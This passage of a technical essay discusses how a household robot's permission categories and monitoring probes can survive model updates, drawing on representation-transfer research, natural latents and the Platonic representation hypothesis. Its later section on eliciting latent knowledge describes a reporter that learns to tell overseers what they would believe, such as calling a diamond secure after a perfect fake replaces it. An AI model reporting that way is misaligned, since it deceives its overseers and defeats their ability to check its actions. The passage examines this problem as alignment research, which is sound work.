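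Angles between objects carry over from one model to another better than positions do. In the opening example, the carton and the jam stay at right angles under any rotation. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) uses this property to describe each case by its angles to a few hundred shared examples, called anchors. A probe trained on those angles in one model can run on another once the new model has processed the same anchors. For the robot, the 200 approved pictures could serve as some of the anchors.

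Bakker and Louizos tested this on language models from several developers. Probes that predicted the correct answers to general-knowledge questions from the MMLU test had an average AUC of 0.962 on the model they were trained on and 0.959 on the others. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the average fell from 0.891 to 0.725. On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85 per cent of their advantage over guessing, so a probe that scored 0.90 on its original model might score 0.84 on another. Transfer sometimes failed even though a probe trained on the new model could find the property easily, so a failed transfer would not show that "packaging" had dissolved.

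Engineers can also fit a linear map from one network to the other. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) used such a map to move probes from a 70-million-parameter model to a 160-million-parameter one. The transferred probes worked reasonably well on most datasets, but on those about programming code and language they did so only after the researchers retrained them.

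### Training the new network to fit old categories

The manufacturer can train the new network so that the old entries still apply, instead of repairing them afterwards. Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2020) developed this approach for face search in *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning*. A face search system stores a vector for every photograph in its collection and compares each new picture's vector with the stored ones. A new network normally makes the stored vectors useless, so the operator has to process the whole collection again.

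Their method, backward-compatible training, keeps the old network's final classifier and adds it to the training of the new one. If φ is the new network's representation, the new network minimises

L(new classifier, φ) + λ L(old classifier, φ),

where L measures classification error and λ sets the weight of compatibility. The old classifier stays fixed. To reduce the second term, training has to put each face where the old classifier already expects it. In the robot, the stored direction for "packaging" would stay put and training would move the cartons to it.

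Shen and colleagues trained the old network on pictures of half the celebrities in a set and the new one on pictures of all of them. They tested whether the system could tell if two pictures showed the same person, allowing one false match in 10,000, and whether it could find a person in a stored collection.

| Pictures compared | Same-person test (%) | Search (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Old network with old network | 77.9 | 59.3 |
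| New network, trained separately, with old | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| New network, penalised for distance from old vectors, with old | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| Compatible new network with old | 80.3 | 67.2 |
| Compatible new network with itself | 85.4 | 73.9 |
| Unconstrained new network with itself | 87.0 | 76.9 |

The compatible network performed better with the old vectors than the old network did. It scored 1.6 points lower on the same-person test and 3.0 points lower on search than a new network trained without the compatibility constraint. Simply penalising the distance between old and new vectors failed, perhaps because it was too restrictive.

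A third network, trained to be compatible with only the second, also worked with the first network's vectors, scoring 54.0 per cent on the same-person test against 56.3 for the second network. This compatibility may not last over dozens of updates. The method failed outright when the researchers changed the old network's type of training loss, and also when they forced all the new network's outputs to be non-negative.

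According to *Towards Universal Backward-Compatible Representation Learning* (2022), these early methods relied heavily on the old training data or classes, which a manufacturer may no longer have. More recent work includes *Spherical Interpolation for Backward-Compatible Multimodal Representations* (2026) and *A Stationary (and Therefore Compatible) Representation is All You Need* (2026). For CLIP, a model that relates pictures to text, *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that penalizing departures from the original representations kept them almost the same, with a similarity of 1.0. But that measure ignores rotation, and the quarter turn in the opening example would also score 1.0, so a whitelist needs a check that uses the stored direction itself.

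### Negative flips

An update can improve a network overall and still break cases that used to work. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call a case a negative flip if the old model classified it correctly and the new one gets it wrong. The negative flip rate is the fraction of tested cases that are negative flips.

Replacing an image classifier called ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 cut the error rate from 30.2 to 25.9 per cent, yet 4.9 per cent of the pictures were negative flips, which the old network had classified correctly and the new one got wrong. The new network must have corrected the old one's mistakes on about 9 per cent of the pictures. Even training the same design twice on the same data produced 6.4 per cent negative flips, with almost no change in the error rate. Fine-tuning the old network instead of training a new one from scratch didn't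 prevent negative flips.

Backward-compatible training left the rate of negative flips, pictures that the old network classified correctly and the new one gets wrong, at 6.4 per cent. It makes old categories usable with the new network, but doesn't make the new network classify each picture as the old one did. Yan and colleagues used "focal distillation", which penalises the new network for departing from the old one's outputs and gives extra weight to pictures that the old one got right. This cut negative flips from 6.4 to 2.4 per cent and raised the error rate only from 30.3 to 30.5 per cent. Too much extra weight raised the error rate to 33.6 per cent and negative flips to 6.9 per cent. Using an ensemble of 16 networks for both the old and the new model reduced negative flips to 1.7 per cent, but running 16 networks takes far more computation than running one.

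The rate counts false admissions and false exclusions equally, which is a serious defect for a whitelist. Suppose an old interpreter makes 30 errors on 1,000 objects, all of them cartons wrongly left in the hall. The new one corrects 22 errors but throws out 12 full jars of jam. The total falls to 20, but the householder is worse off. The manufacturer should count the jars separately and reject the update because of them.

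### Three maintenance policies

The manufacturer can keep the old network as a frozen interpreter, refit each entry from its labelled examples, or constrain the new network to stay compatible. The best choice depends partly on distinctions that the labels don't record. Suppose again that four of the 200 approved items were paint-thinner cans. The householder and the old network both classified them as ordinary tins, so their label is just "packaging", but the new network can distinguish the two.

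A frozen interpreter classifies the same picture the same way for as long as it is kept running, and rotation inside the new network can't affect it. Running this second network takes extra memory and time. The interpreter will still admit the cans, though, because it can't distinguish them from tins. The rest of the robot now can, and may pick the cans first. The old interpreter also needs the kind of input it was built for. If the robot plans in the new network's internal numbers, the planned outcome must be converted back into a picture before the old interpreter can classify it.

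Refitting uses what the new network has learned and usually gives the best accuracy. On Tsatsos's successors, freshly trained probes scored between 0.881 and 0.958, against 0.872 to 0.942 for the transferred ones. But the four cans are labeled "yes", so refitting teaches the new interpreter to admit them. If the 200 items had included no cans, the labels wouldn't determine whether it admits cans, and the result could depend on chance. Realigning the activity without labels avoids this dependence on chance by keeping the old boundary, but it also keeps that boundary's blind spot.

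Constraining the new network is convenient when there are many entries, because a single training run can cover them all. For the cans, however, it preserves the mistake. Focal distillation would treat the old network's "packaging" as a correct answer and, at the recommended setting, give those pictures six times the weight of pictures the old network got wrong. The new network may still represent solvent elsewhere in its activity, but the entry won't use it.

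For permissions, it seems best to keep the frozen interpreter alongside a refitted one and have the robot discard an object only if both classify it as permitted. The update can then add refusals, but it can't permit anything the frozen interpreter would have rejected from the same picture. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) uses a similar arrangement for question answering, in which the only change allowed to an existing answer is to withhold it, and a threshold limits how many correct answers are lost. For a protective condition, the rule should be reversed, so that the robot stops if either interpreter detects a person.

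The manufacturer shouldn't keep every updated interpreter and give each a veto. If each wrongly refused 2 per cent of good cases independently, ten of them together would accept only about 82 per cent. Keeping only the original interpreter and the latest refit avoids this. Neither will exclude the cans until somebody corrects their labels, and somebody must still decide which new subtypes should inherit a permission.

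### A test set for each entry

Whichever policy the manufacturer chooses, each entry needs its own fixed test set, which engineers run at every update. The set should contain things the householder would permit, things she would refuse, and many near misses, such as full jars and boxes of letters. Engineers must store the original pictures and sensor readings, because saved activity from the old network cannot be used to test a new one.

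The number of refusals in the test set limits what a pass can prove. If the interpreter correctly refuses all of 300 representative objects, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that it would wrongly admit fewer than about 1 per cent of such objects. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 requires about 3,000 objects, all correctly refused. Engineers should set the threshold using examples outside the test set.

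Comparison with a simpler classifier helps to show whether the set is too easy. Tsatsos compared his probes with a classifier given only the text of each request. On the collection built to defeat keyword matching, the text classifier scored 0.728 and the base probes scored 0.878 to 0.931. On the other collection, the text classifier scored 0.640 and the weakest probe scored only 0.669. For "packaging", the simpler classifier could use only colour and size. If it does as well as the network, the set doesn't show that the network has learned anything more.

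An engineer should check every negative flip before treating it as a fault. If the set contains a paint-thinner can labelled "packaging, permitted", a new interpreter that refuses the can will appear worse than the old one. The engineer should show the householder what the can held, correct the label if she wants the can kept out of the bin, and rerun the old interpreter on the corrected set to make the comparison fair.

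## Categories that different models must share

A test set can show that an update broke an entry, but only after the manufacturer has built the new model. The householder would benefit from starting with categories that any good successor will also have. Some categories look more durable than others. A new model of the kitchen will almost certainly distinguish hot from cold, but it may have no equivalent of "things from the hall".

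### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth (2021) gave a reason to expect some categories to last in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*. He argued that in most physical systems, only a small part of the detail matters to anything far away. A pan of soup contains an enormous number of molecules, but a cook across the room needs to know little more than its temperature. He proposed that summaries like temperature are the concepts people normally use, and that many kinds of learner will arrive at roughly the same ones.

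If he is right, a householder who writes her entries in such categories can worry less about updates, because each new model will contain the same categories in some form. Engineers would still have to find those categories. Wentworth's ultimate aim was an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that would identify the abstractions in an environment and write them in a standard format.

A commenter on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* thought the strong form of the hypothesis was pretty much false. People have nearly identical brains, yet different languages, cultures and academic fields develop different abstractions. For instance, the packaging trade and householders disagree about what counts as a full jar. This is a good objection to the claim that learners share all their categories. They might still share some, and someone writing a whitelist needs to know which.

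### When one model must contain another's category

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives a condition under which a category is certain to carry over from an old model to a new one. Suppose both models assign exactly the same probabilities to two observable things, X₁ and X₂. The old model explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ with a hidden variable, or latent, called A, and the new model explains it with its own latent, B. The theorem relies on two properties that a latent can have.

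- **Mediation:** once you know the variable, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. For A, this means P(X₁, X₂ | A) = P(X₁ | A) P(X₂ | A).
- **Redundancy:** either observable alone is enough to work out the variable, so A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

The temperature of a gas in a closed tank nearly has both properties. A thermometer at either end can measure it, and once you know it, you can learn almost nothing more about the motions of the molecules at one end from those at the other. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable with both properties a natural latent.

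They assume that A and B both mediate, since each is supposed to explain everything that connects the observables. Under that assumption, A is guaranteed to be a function of whatever B the new model uses if and only if A is also redundant.

Redundancy is enough because each value of B allows only one value of A. Given a value of B, X₁ and X₂ are independent because B mediates between them, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are also independent. If A could still be either 0 or 1, independence would sometimes make one of these quantities 0 and the other 1, which is impossible because both always equal A.

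To see why redundancy is necessary, suppose the new model uses X₁ as its hidden variable B. X₁ mediates trivially, because once you know X₁, looking at it again adds nothing. If A must be a function of B even in this case, A must be a function of X₁. The same argument with X₂ shows that A must also be a function of X₂.

The first half of the proof does not require A to mediate. This helps the householder, because "packaging" doesn't explain everything that two views of a carton have in common, such as their shade of brown. Her category only has to be redundant, as long as the new model's variables mediate.

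In practice both properties hold only approximately. The approximate version measures uncertainty by entropy, in bits: an even choice between yes and no carries one bit, and a settled question carries none. Let ε_red be the most uncertainty about A that remains after seeing either observable alone. Let ε_med be the error in B's mediation, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the actual probabilities and those that exact mediation would give. Then

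H(A | B) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red,

where H(A | B) is the uncertainty about A that remains once you know B. The bound gets worse as the number of observables grows, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping many small observations into two large ones.

### Two batches of coin flips

In their worked example, Carol flips a coin in two batches of 1,000. She considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely for the coin's bias, which is its probability of heads. The flips are independent once the bias is known, so the bias mediates exactly between the batches. It is only approximately redundant, because either batch alone lets her estimate the bias to within about 1/√1000, or 0.03, rather than learn its exact value.

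The calculation therefore uses a coarser variable, the median of the first batch, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. If the first batch has 700 heads, the second will almost certainly have a majority of heads too. The second batch leaves real doubt about the first median only when the bias is close to 0.5. About 6 per cent of coins have a bias between 0.47 and 0.53, and the doubt for these is close to a full bit, so the average should be about 0.06 bits, and the exact figure is 0.058. With ε_med = 0 and ε_red = 0.058, the bound is about 0.12 bits.

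A new model might have no variable for bias and instead describe the coin's centre of mass and the movement of Carol's wrist. But if its variables explain why the two batches resemble each other, they must also determine which side came up more often, with no more than 0.12 bits of uncertainty, the amount in a yes-or-no question with a 1.6 per cent chance of "yes".

### What a whitelist needs beyond the theorem

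The theorem assumes that both models make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, but they can disagree about everything else. Manufacturers usually update a model to improve its predictions, so an engineer could look for categories in parts of the world that the old model already predicted well. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could do the same to make their concepts compatible with later theories.

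Two models can nearly agree about X₁ and X₂ and still have very different natural latents. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives a counterexample with a channel that carries million-bit messages. One model assigns almost all its probability to the output being a copy of the input, and the other assigns almost all of its probability to the two being unrelated. Each gives the other's hypothesis a probability of about one in a quadrillion. By the usual measure, the models' predictions are only about 50 bits apart, but their natural latents differ by a million bits, because the first model's latent is the whole message and the second model needs no latent.

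A single garbled message would turn the first model into the second. A robot that completely trusted the labels printed on boxes could likewise lose a category after finding one mislabeled box. A commenter asked whether these jumps are a fault, since one short paper can rightly change how scientists think about the brain. Such jumps may be good reasoning, but an entry that depends on the lost category still fails.

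The same post describes a partial repair, which builds each model's latent by randomly redrawing each observable given the others. In the example, the models then roughly agree about what each value of the latent implies for the messages. The repair also works in general, but the post calls its error bound mediocre because the bound grows with the number of variables.

*A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* suggests a more practical check. An analyst who combines several models of share prices can look for a variable that remains a natural latent however she changes the models' weights. Such a variable is approximately natural in each separate model. If an intern's model produces random prices, the variable will fail the check once that model gets enough weight. A manufacturer could combine the robot's last few versions in the same way and prefer categories that pass,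 though the check can't cover versions that don't exist yet.

Even when the theorem applies, it proves only that a function from B to A exists, without providing that function. De Blanc's method, by contrast, produced an explicit map for a small corridor. The proof allows B to be a raw photograph. "Packaging" would then be a function of the photograph, but computing that function is the image-recognition problem the engineers started with. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents must still do the hard work of finding out which words refer to which latents.

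The theorem also guarantees only that a variable carries over to the new model, not which of its values to permit. If an entry permits Carol to use "nearly fair" coins, the bias may carry over, but somebody has to decide that "nearly fair" means a bias from 0.45 to 0.55. Coins close to either limit then cause the same doubt as coins close to 0.5 did before. With two limits, the redundancy error is about 0.12 bits and the bound is about 0.23 bits. Because only a tenth of the coins qualify, the initial uncertainty about whether a coin is permitted is only 0.47 bits, so the guarantee may leave half of it unresolved.

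Narrowing the range further would weaken the guarantee even more. This is a drawback of conservative concepts, because a larger share of the cases they include lie near a boundary that the next model may place differently.

### Evidence from separately trained networks

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that increasingly capable networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality even when some learn from pictures and others from text. They tested this with 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each pair, they found the ten pictures that an image network treated as most similar to its picture and the ten captions that a language model treated as most similar to its caption, then counted how many pairs appeared in both lists. The overlap was larger for better language models.

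Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated this with far more data. With 1,024 pairs, one image network and one language model shared 13.5 per cent of their ten nearest neighbours, against about 1 per cent by chance. With 15 million pairs, they shared only 0.8 per cent. In a small collection, the closest match to a picture of a car may be any other car. In a large one, the image network's closest match may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car. When the researchers instead compared the nearest 1 per cent of the collection, the overlap stayed stable as the collection grew. They conclude that image and text models share broad categories but organise the details differently.

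For the household robot, this suggests that a successor will distinguish cartons from cats but may not sort cartons into the same kinds. The successor is more likely to sort them the same way if the manufacturer replaces one image network with another, because pairs of networks of the same kind stayed in agreement as the collection grew.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, asked how much of the apparent convergence comes from the way similarity is measured. Some similarity scores rise when networks are wider, even if their contents are unrelated. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which favours deeper networks. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced.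 This cut the correlation between similarity and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA, a standard measure of overall similarity. For a measure based on shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. As language ability rose, the networks agreed more about which items are close to each other, but not about how close they are.

That conclusion is still in dispute:

- You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, compared minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the items. They found that networks also converge on which items these larger structures connect, though much less on the distances.
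- Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that about 88 per cent of the shared links simply join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the trees mostly repeat the earlier evidence. They also trace part of the fall that Koepke and colleagues found to the shorter distances that ten neighbours cover in a larger collection. They argue that correcting for the best of many layers can itself remove a trend, and regard overall convergence as an open question.

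A whitelist author can choose a rule before this dispute is settled. An entry that admits anything within a fixed distance of an approved carton depends on distances, for which the evidence of convergence between models is weakest. A rule that admits an object when most of its nearest neighbours are approved items has a better chance of surviving a change of model. The collection still needs to include refused items, because otherwise a full jar of jam would have only approved neighbours and the rule would admit it.

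### Translation without matched examples

If two networks arrange things similarly enough, software should be able to match their representations without being told which belong together. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this with text embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network uses to represent passages of text. They trained a translator on one network's embeddings of a million passages and another network's embeddings of a million different passages. The training rewarded translated embeddings that resembled the second network's own, returned to the originals when translated back, and kept the same relations to one another.

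The researchers then checked how often a passage's translated embedding was closer to that passage's true embedding than to any other in the test batch.

| Test | Correct matches, lowest to highest pair of networks |
|---|---|
| Passages like those in training | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 53–100% |
| Medical records, networks with the same underlying design | 46–100% |
| Medical records, networks with different designs | 1–60% |
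| Familiar passages, to or from CLIP, which also learned from pictures | 0–72% |

The first row is strong evidence of shared structure, because the translator never saw the same passage in both forms. But a whitelist has to work on unfamiliar things, and the results for those were much less reliable. For one pair of networks, translated medical records had an average cosine similarity of 0.85 to their targets, but only 8 per cent were matched to the right record. A translated whitelist entry might therefore be close to "packaging" and still pick out the wrong objects.

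The method also needs plenty of data. In one test, 81 per cent of matches were correct when the sample from one of the networks was reduced to 50,000 passages, but only 1 per cent were correct with 10,000. A manufacturer can run the same pictures through both models, so it has little reason to do without matched examples. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) extends unmatched translation to pictures and text, and presents this as support for a strong form of the Platonic hypothesis.

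### Similar representations and different verdicts

Networks can represent an input similarly and still act on it differently. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 16 language models on 800 reasoning problems. They divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict, better than chance, whether the model's answer would be right. The models' average CKA similarity was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. Except in mathematics, the models were also more alike on problems most of them failed than on problems most of them solved.

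Their comparison with untrained models is more damaging to the Platonic hypothesis. Networks with random weights had a similarity of 0.864, and trained ones 0.612. The individual numbers mean little, because Usama and Chang used raw CKA, the kind of score that Gröger and colleagues found to be inflated in wide networks. But if random networks can score this high, a high score is no evidence that two networks have learned the same categories.

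Shared training data may also explain some of the convergence. Usama and Chang cite earlier work that identified overlap in data and tasks as a cause. Convergence that depends on shared data is good enough for a manufacturer that trains each version on much the same pictures. It is less reassuring when an update adds new sources, such as the warehouse pictures from which the robot learned to label full jars as packaging.

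*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) objects that nobody can assess the Platonic hypothesis until its supporters specify what they are comparing and which differences count. For a whitelist, only differences that change a verdict count. Two models could agree about every object's neighbours but disagree about which objects count as "packaging".

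Most of these experiments used networks that classify or describe things. A household robot also has to predict the effects of its actions, and *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence in models that make such predictions as largely unexplored.

### Human categories and model categories

The householder also needs the robot's categories to match hers. Wentworth and Lorell offer some evidence that they might. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples. They couldn't do this if they had to consider every conceivable meaning, so they must already have a short list of likely ones. Neural networks also appear to contain many concepts that people recognise.

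*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes a more direct test. If brains and networks converge on the same representation, networks that are larger, or trained on more tasks or several kinds of data, should match recordings of brain activity more closely. Even a close match would not fully answer the householder's question, because two people with very similar brains can disagree about whether to keep a box.

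*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the related worry that some of the measured alignment may be spurious correlation rather than shared content. It suggests examining how a network uses its representations in a task, which the swap and removal tests are also meant to do.

### Does "packaging" qualify?

Whether something is packaging depends partly on what people want it for. One household throws out a watchmaker's presentation case, while another keeps an identical one. If X₁ and X₂ are photographs of the case from two sides, neither shows whether the owner wants to keep it, so "packaging" in the householder's sense isn't redundant. "Cardboard" comes much closer to being redundant, because either end of a carton shows what it is made of.

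But the robot can also watch people. Let X₁ be how an object looked when it arrived and X₂ be what somebody later did with it. Things that arrive wrapped round a product tend to end up in the bin, and a model that predicts both X₁ and X₂ must connect them. A category based on human purposes can therefore be close to natural if the observables include human behaviour.

How closely the models' categories must match depends on how reliable the clues are. Suppose half of all objects are packaging, and each observable correctly indicates whether an object is packaging nine times in ten, with independent errors. Each observable then leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, and the theorem's bound is 0.94 bits. Whether an object is packaging is only one bit of information, so this bound guarantees almost nothing. If each observable is right 99 times in 100, the bound falls to 0.16 bits. Grouping clues also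 lowers the bound. If each observable consists of five independent clues that are each right nine times in ten, the majority is right about 99.1 per cent of the time, and the bound is at most about 0.14 bits.

Exceptions are much harder for models to share, because often only one piece of evidence reveals them. The robot can tell that a shoebox holds letters only by looking inside. It may have no evidence that the householder wants to keep the presentation case until she mentions it. Watching more households teaches the robot what people usually do with such cases, but not what she will do with hers. A successor is therefore likely to share the ordinary core of "packaging" but may miss the exceptions that make the permission dangerous.

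The theorem also doesn't determine which of several kinds the householder's samples represent. Adragna, a forum commenter, points out that a collection of dogs contains one natural latent for dogs and others for subsets, such as the grey, three-legged ones. Similarly, "packaging" and "packaging small enough to fit in the hall" could both carry over to the next model.

She can improve her chances by writing the entry in categories that the robot can detect in several ways. "Discard cardboard that is empty" is narrower than "discard packaging", but the robot can check whether a carton is empty by weighing it, shaking it or looking inside. For things she wants to keep, she can add a feature that is easy to detect by putting the same bright sticker on every side. Any model that fully explains why the sides match must then represent the sticker, though this protects only the things she remembers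 to mark.

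## Training a model to report whether a case falls under an entry

The robot's world model may already represent what is inside a shoebox that nobody has marked with a sticker. If the model correctly predicts how much the box will weigh and how its contents will slide, some part of the model probably represents the letters. An engineer could train the model to answer questions about what it represents, including whether something falls under an entry. The difficulty is making sure the answers depend on the contents of the box rather than on what a person would guess from looking at it.

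Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). They use "latent knowledge" to mean information that a model uses to make its predictions but that its overseers can't see in those predictions. The problem of eliciting it is usually called ELK. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, which makes it another version of the translation problem.

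### The diamond in the vault

In the standard example, an AI system controls a vault to protect a diamond. A predictor uses the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, another model learns to imitate their judgments, and the system searches for actions that lead to good-looking footage.

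Many of these actions are too complicated for people to follow. One series might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake that looks perfect on camera. But if the predictor correctly forecasts the footage because it accounts for the fake, it must represent the swap in some form. Extra cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want safety to depend on adding sensors faster than the system finds ways around them.

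"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposes adding a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Engineers can train the reporter only on cases where people are confident of the answer, such as footage of a weak AI system whose attempts at tampering are obvious. The hope is that it will also answer honestly when people can't tell what happened.

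Christiano and colleagues test this hope by supposing that both the predictor and the person reason with Bayes nets, sets of variables joined by probabilistic links. The predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space. The person has one for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the robber's bag". A reporter could learn to be a direct translator, which finds the point that holds the diamond and looks up which of the person's values covers that point. Or it could learn to be a human simulator, which takes only the footage and the actions and works out what a person would conclude from them.

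| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | Label in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | In the vault | In the vault | In the vault |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | Gone | In the vault | None |

The two reporters give the same answers on every labelled case, so they have the same training error. If the people who label the footage sometimes make predictable mistakes, the human simulator fits the labels better than the honest one.

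Christiano and colleagues considered several ways of improving the labels and described a plausible case in which each would fail. One idea is to let a person operate the vault, try to fool the other people watching, and then supply the labels. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits one that the observers happen not to consider, so a reporter that imitates the observers gets the answer wrong. But a reporter could check all hundred for the observers, which would let it fit every label and still miss an attack that relied on undiscovered physics.

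AI assistants could help people learn the missing physics, but training a system that can explain something to people may take far more computation than training one that only predicts it. Another idea is to search directly for the world model that would let people make the best predictions. However, that model might contain no variable for "diamond", much as a robot with a model of surfaces and weights has no class for packaging. People who adopted it would then know how to label only the footage.

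ARC later ran a contest for proposals, and *ELK prize results* lists among its honourable mentions a strategy of rewarding reporters that are sensitive to what is actually happening. For example, the diamond might be safe in one world and stolen in another, where the thief has hacked the camera to show the same footage. A human simulator has to give the same answer in both worlds, so a reward for telling them apart would count against it. The weakness seems to be that the worlds differ in many ways, so a reporter could earn the reward by responding to, for instance, the state of the camera's circuits, without answering any more honestly about the diamond.

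### What the householder would say and what she would say if she knew

When asked "Is this packaging?", the robot's reporter might give the answer that fits the object or the answer a person would give from the camera picture. Suppose a sealed cardboard box contains old letters. The householder would take it for packaging if she saw only the picture, but would refuse permission if she looked inside. Both kinds of reporter could match every label she has given and still give different answers about this box.

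The human simulator is less plainly wrong here than in the vault, because the householder's opinion determines whether she wants to keep a presentation case, while the diamond's location doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But a whitelist needs the judgment she would make if she had the relevant facts, and the simulator gives the judgment she makes without them.

It therefore seems best to separate questions of fact from the decision about what is permitted. Christiano and colleagues address only a "narrow" version of ELK, which covers concrete questions with clear answers and leaves out borderline cases. The robot could ask the reporter questions of that kind, such as "Is there anything in this box?" and "Did this can hold solvent?" The householder could then decide, directly or through a rule she has approved, whether full boxes and solvent cans may go out. Somebody still has to think of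 the questions, because a reporter that answers only about contents won't reveal that an empty box is a collector's item.

Training on her past labels can also produce the wrong reporter. Suppose again that she approved 200 items from photographs, including four cans of paint thinner that she mistook for soup tins. A reporter that predicts her reaction to the photograph agrees with all 200 labels, while one that correctly predicts what she would permit if she knew the facts agrees with 196, so ordinary training would favour the first.

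The manufacturer can easily fix much of this by borrowing the idea of the informed operator. An engineer could pack some boxes, seal them, let the robot handle them, and label each one by what she put inside. A model that simulates a person looking at a photograph would then give wrong answers in training. This remedy doesn't solve ELK in the worst case, because it can't cover facts that no human knows. But people could find out most of what makes it unsafe for a household robot to throw something out simply by looking.

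### Automated ontology identification

There is an argument that no automatic method could go further and guarantee a trustworthy reporter from a limited set of labels. It starts with a question that has a true yes-or-no answer for every case in a set C. People can recognise the cases in a smaller "easy set" E and answer the question perfectly for each of them. For the robot, E might be transparent bags and open boxes.

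A decision boundary B is the set of cases to which a reporter answers "yes". It is conservative if it never includes a case whose true answer is "no", although it may leave out cases whose true answer is "yes". It is helpful relative to E if it includes at least one case outside E. An automated ontology identifier would be a method that takes

- the question and the easy set;
- a finite set of cases from E with error-free labels;
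- a predictor whose internal activity makes a solution possible, in the sense that some simple function of that activity gives a conservative and helpful boundary;

and returns a reporter whose boundary is both conservative and helpful. A conservative concept aims at the same kind of caution, but without a guarantee.

Suppose the method has turned the starting boundary B₀ into a new one, B₁, which includes a sealed box. B₁ is conservative, so the box is permitted. Neither boundary contains a false "yes", so their union B₀ ∪ B₁ doesn't either. The engineers can add the sealed box to the easy set as a labelled case, train another predictor, perhaps on different sensors, and run the method again. If they can always find a suitable predictor while any permitted case is still missing, the process can't stop changing the boundary until it contains every permitted case in C.

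The method's proponents think this is too much to expect from a few labelled bags and boxes, because how a category extends to unfamiliar cases depends on what people want from it. Suppose a machine could replace an object with its exact mirror image, down to the molecules. A mirror-image diamond would serve its owner just as well, but a mirror-image dog would look healthy at first and then starve, because its body couldn't use any food on Earth. A method that judged both cases correctly would have to reflect what people value in diamonds and in dogs, yet its labels would contain only answers to factual questions about easy cases. The proponents argue that stopping before the strange cases doesn't avoid the problem, because the method would need to reflect the same values to stop in the right place.

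The proponents looked for a formal contradiction and didn't find one, but they hadn't shown that the repeated process would converge either. They offered the argument as a step towards a possible impossibility proof.

Critics have replied that the true category doesn't have to be defined for every case. A reporter could recognise easy cases, answer some clear but difficult ones, and return "ambiguous" for the rest. A planner could then choose among plans that get a clear "yes", without having to determine whether a diamond is still a diamond after someone takes it apart and rebuilds it. This reply suits a whitelist especially well, because the robot can treat "ambiguous" as a refusal. The proponents would say that recognising ambiguity also takes knowledge of human values. That is partly true, but the labels contain some of this knowledge. If every approved carton was both cardboard and empty,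 the robot can detect that the two always occurred together and return "ambiguous" for a full cardboard box.

Another reply is that the method lacks the information to settle some cases. Imagine two households whose easy cases and labels are identical, though one wants to keep foil pouches and the other doesn't. If nothing else available to the method differs between them, a conservative method has to answer "no" to foil pouches in both. Running it again doesn't help, because each round only works out what the original labels and sensor data already implied. On this view, it is implausible to assume that there will still be suitable predictors however far the boundary has grown. The more strange cases C contains, the stronger that assumption becomes, which explains why it has surprising consequences.

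The definition of "helpful" is also very weak. A method could satisfy it forever by accepting cartons with one more strip of tape each round, without reaching a new kind of packaging.

The argument is most useful as a warning about reporters that are good but not perfect. If an engineer feeds a reporter's confident answers back in as labels, and each new label independently has a 99 per cent chance of being right, the chance that 300 of them are all right is about 5 per cent. Training several reporters and accepting only the cases they all accept would reduce the errors, but by less than if their errors were independent, because reporters trained on the same cases tend to make the same mistakes.

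### A theorem about training by feedback

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) do prove an impossibility result, but about something different. They represent training as a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show which variables influence which. Some variables describe the world, some are decisions, and some are rewards. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the decision-maker can observe that variable.

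Let Y be whether a closed box is empty. The robot observes the box's weight and how it sounds, which Y influences, and gives an answer D. An evaluator, such as the householder looking at a photograph, makes her own best guess E, and the robot earns a reward of 1 if D matches E and 0 otherwise. Y is latent for her because she doesn't observe it directly, so the reward can depend on Y only through her guess.

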